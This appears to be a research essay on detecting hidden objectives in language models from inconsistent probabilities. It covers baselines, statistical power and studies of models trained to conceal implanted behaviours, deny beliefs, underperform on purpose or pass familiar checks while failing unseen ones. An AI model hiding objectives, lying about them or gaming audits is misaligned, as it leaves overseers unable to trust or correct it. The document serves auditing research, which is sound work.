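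### Why zero is the wrong reference point

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, used inconsistency and direction together to look for hidden objectives in 16 language models. They gave each model a list of which people can contact which others, along with rules such as transitivity, and asked whether one person could reach another. They calculated two scores:

- The intention score is the logarithm of the model's accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" divided by its accuracy on equally difficult questions with the answer "no". They also asked each question in reverse form to cancel out any preference for the words themselves.
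- The behaviour score is how often the model gets a long question wrong but a short, related question right in the same conversation.

Both scores rose as the questions got harder for most models. Wu and colleagues take an intention score near zero to mean that a model has no detectable hidden objective, and they treat high values of both scores as strong evidence of deception. They acknowledge that neither score is enough alone. A false belief can raise the intention score, and a model that is too weak for the long questions can have a high behaviour score.

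One ordinary weakness can raise both scores. Suppose a model often fails to detect a missing link in a long chain of contacts. It gets 90% of the long "yes" questions right but only 50% of the long "no" questions, so its intention score is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the model always detects the missing link in a short question, it also contradicts itself on half of the broken chains. Reversing the wording doesn't remove the effect, because the model still treats the chain as complete. A missing link is harder to detect in a longer chain, so both scores would also rise with difficulty.

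Interpreting the scores would require comparing them with a goal-free baseline, meaning the scores of a model with the same weakness but no hidden objective.

### What a matched baseline requires

The comparison networks should have the same architecture, training data and training procedure as the network under audit, and they should answer the same queries. Matching them only on accuracy isn't enough, because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models identical prompts and measured incoherence by the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee, per unit staked. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100, while the models' average squared errors all fell between 0.197 and 0.216.

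Measured incoherence also depends on the questions asked. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of questions fixed but chose some sets with tighter logical connections. The average profit was about 0.001 higher for the tightly connected sets about two stocks and 0.002 higher for those about two days. For scale, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.002 on the basic questions. If an auditor asked the suspect network more closely connected questions than the comparison networks, the suspect would look less coherent for that reason alone.

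An auditor cannot easily certify that the comparison networks have no goals, because checking directly would require the reliable test for hidden objectives that the auditor is trying to build. Matching the networks more closely to the audited model makes this problem worse. If the training procedure tends to produce a particular objective, networks trained the same way will probably share it. Their residuals will then be biased in the same direction as the audited model's, and subtracting the baseline will remove the evidence. A simple model based on word counts is more certain to be free of goals, but its errors are a poor guide to a transformer's.

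Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks independently and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. A baseline has the same limitation.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by testing for one suspected objective, because the comparison networks then only have to lack that objective. The auditor could also compare a network's incoherence on queries related to the suspected objective with its incoherence on unrelated queries. This keeps the weights and training identical, but the queries differ, so the auditor has to match them for rarity and difficulty.

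### How many queries would an audit need?

Suppose the auditor knows the baseline average and has n residuals from the suspect network, measured as log ratios. If the residuals are independent with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the baseline. To detect a real shift δ 80% of the time, the shift must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This requires

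n = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

A shift of −0.1 lowers probabilities by about 10%, for example from 2% to 1.8%. The table uses assumed values throughout:

| σ | Distortion | Average shift | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% lower on every query | 0.1 | about 500 |
| 0.08 | 10% lower on every query | 0.1 | about 5 |
| 0.8 | Half the true value on every query | 0.69 | about 10 |
| 0.8 | Half the true value on 1% of queries | 0.0069 | about 100,000 |

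The value of 0.8 is roughly the size of the gaps that Young and colleagues measured in RoBERTa, but those gaps are average absolute differences, not standard deviations. If the underlying differences followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the 0.836 for RoBERTa-base would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.05, and the first row would need about 860 queries.

Ordinary incoherence therefore makes small distortions hard to detect. With σ at 0.8 and only 50 queries, the auditor would detect the 10% distortion about 14% of the time. Ordinary incoherence also causes false alarms when the auditor uses the wrong reference point. If goal-free networks of this kind have an average residual of −0.1, an auditor who compares each network's average residual with zero on 500 queries will flag 80% of them.

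The last row matters most for safety. Distorting only a few critical answers barely affects an average over all queries, so the auditor has to guess which answers those are and test them separately.

Detection is much harder when related queries share errors. If every pair of residuals has a correlation of just 0.01, 500 queries carry as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the standard error never falls below 0.08, however many queries the auditor asks. Detecting a shift of 0.1 with 80% power requires a standard error of 0.036, so no number of queries is enough. An auditor who wrongly treats the 500 residuals as independent will also flag about 42% of goal-free networks instead of 5%.

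Asking the same question again doesn't solve this. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times and got the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. They also grouped their data by date when calculating confidence intervals, because they had drawn pairs of stocks from the same dates.

In practice, the auditor also has to estimate the baseline. If the auditor gives the suspect and a comparison network separate sets of questions, detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,000 questions per network. If both get the same questions and their residuals have a correlation of 0.9, about 100 are enough, because most of the ordinary error cancels. But the auditor can't estimate how much networks differ by chance from one comparison network. If average residuals vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.1 is only two standard deviations from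 a typical network, however many questions the auditor asks.

### Goal-free reasons for a suspicious pattern

Residuals could be larger on important questions and lean in one direction even in a network with no objective. High-stakes topics, such as a new pathogen, are often rare in the training data. The auditor should therefore pair a question about the pathogen with one that has similar probabilities and logical connections but concerns something equally rare and harmless, such as an obscure comet. If the residuals are just as large for the comet, rarity is the more likely explanation.

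Human writing is slanted. Advertisements rarely mention defects, while customer reviews often do. A network trained on both might give a low probability of a defect when the question resembles an advertisement and a higher one when it resembles a review. The contradiction would favour the manufacturer on every product, even though the network has no objective of increasing sales. Comparison networks trained on the same text should have the same slant, so subtracting theirs from the tested network's would remove it. But if the tested network learned an objective from that text, the comparison networks may have learned it too, and the subtraction could hide it.

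A model may also reproduce the motives of the people whose text it predicts. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. If a model accurately predicts what a dishonest salesman will say next, its output will be a false statement about the product that favours a sale. The auditor can look for this by changing the speaker. If the bias reverses when the speaker is a rival salesman, the model is probably predicting each person's motives. A bias towards the same outcome for every speaker would be harder to explain this way, though the model may be imitating a typical author when it has little information about the actual one.

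In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, the largest increases in incoherence came from a note with an uninformed guess of 70% and a note expressing optimism about the stock. Some questions about important decisions naturally contain guesses and emotions, so they may also produce more incoherence for reasons unrelated to the decision.

### What exposed implanted objectives

Researchers have deliberately trained models to have hidden objectives, usually to find out which auditing methods work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a reward system it could exploit, according to *Spilling the Beans* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues then trained the model to conceal its objective. Four human teams who didn't know the objective looked for it, and three found it.

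Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained all the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The table gives the percentage of audits in which at least one guess was right:

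| What the investigator could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

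The method meant to induce honesty did worst because the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. It averaged 51.3% across tools for models that had learned their behaviour from descriptions and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

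Some of these discoveries came from comparing answers that should have agreed. When the model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote messages as the user, many of its imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then asked it for feedback while posing as people from different AI companies, and noticed that the feedback differed.

The clearest contradiction comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which trained models to act on a hidden belief about the user's gender but deny knowing it. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model used the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The same idea would work with probabilities instead of statements. If a model gives a 50% chance that the user is female but uses feminine forms 95% of the time, the gap is a residual.

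Cooney and colleagues also question whether many earlier models were lying. A model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it, or may repeat it by habit. The researchers found limited evidence of hidden beliefs in seven existing families of such models, so they built 13 new ones whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. If a model sincerely believes a false forecast, its related answers may fit that forecast, so its residuals would be small.

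On these 13 models, two existing lie detectors had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. A newer detector reached 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning was revealing.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results for eight models with hidden goals. It compares each model's lies about its own goal with a baseline of the same model's honest answers about goals it doesn't have. In the median model, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity) ranked a lie above an honest answer about 91% of the time, and asking the model itself worked equally well. But four kinds of probe scored only 60 to 64% on a model that deliberately underperforms at maths.

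The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the contrast. Unlike the ranking measure, balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off that separates lies from honest answers. If implanting an objective raises a detector's scores on all of a model's answers, a cut-off set on other models will fail even when lies still score higher than honest answers. Choosing a reference point for residuals is difficult for the same reason.

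These audits looked for the behaviour itself, for admissions, or for traces in the models' reasoning and internal activity. None of them measured whether the models' probabilities were compatible.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train three groups of copies of one pretrained network. One group would learn to favour a fictional company, Arden, by giving forecasts that attract investment to it. Another would learn to favour its rival, Bex, in the same way. The third would receive the same amount of training on similar text that favours neither company. Each group would need several copies trained with different random seeds, because networks also differ by chance.

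The researchers would first have to check that the Arden and Bex copies still had accurate estimates in contexts where nobody was going to invest. They would then ask every copy the same logically related questions, only some of which affected an investment. They would decide beforehand which answers to examine and which direction of distortion to expect.

If the copies distort their answers, the Arden and Bex residuals should shift in opposite directions. Subtracting one group's residuals from the other's would cancel their shared errors and double the signal. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a distortion of 0.1 in each group would then take about 25 shared questions instead of 100. This works only because the researchers know both objectives, and an auditor of a real system has no copy with the opposite objective.

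An auditor could draw questions from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which provides 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. The paper also tests a system that corrects a forecaster's answers by comparing them with its answers to related questions. The corrected answers were more consistent on the checks used for the correction but not on others. A network trained to pass an auditor's usual checks might likewise still fail unfamiliar ones, which is a reason to keep some kinds of check in reserve.

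The experiment would also have to include many goal-free copies. Even if every copy with a hidden objective has a pattern, the pattern is 100 times as common in them only if at most 1% of goal-free copies have it. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, researchers would need to test about 300 goal-free copies and find the pattern in none of them. The result would still apply only to networks derived from the same pretrained network, because its copies share its errors.
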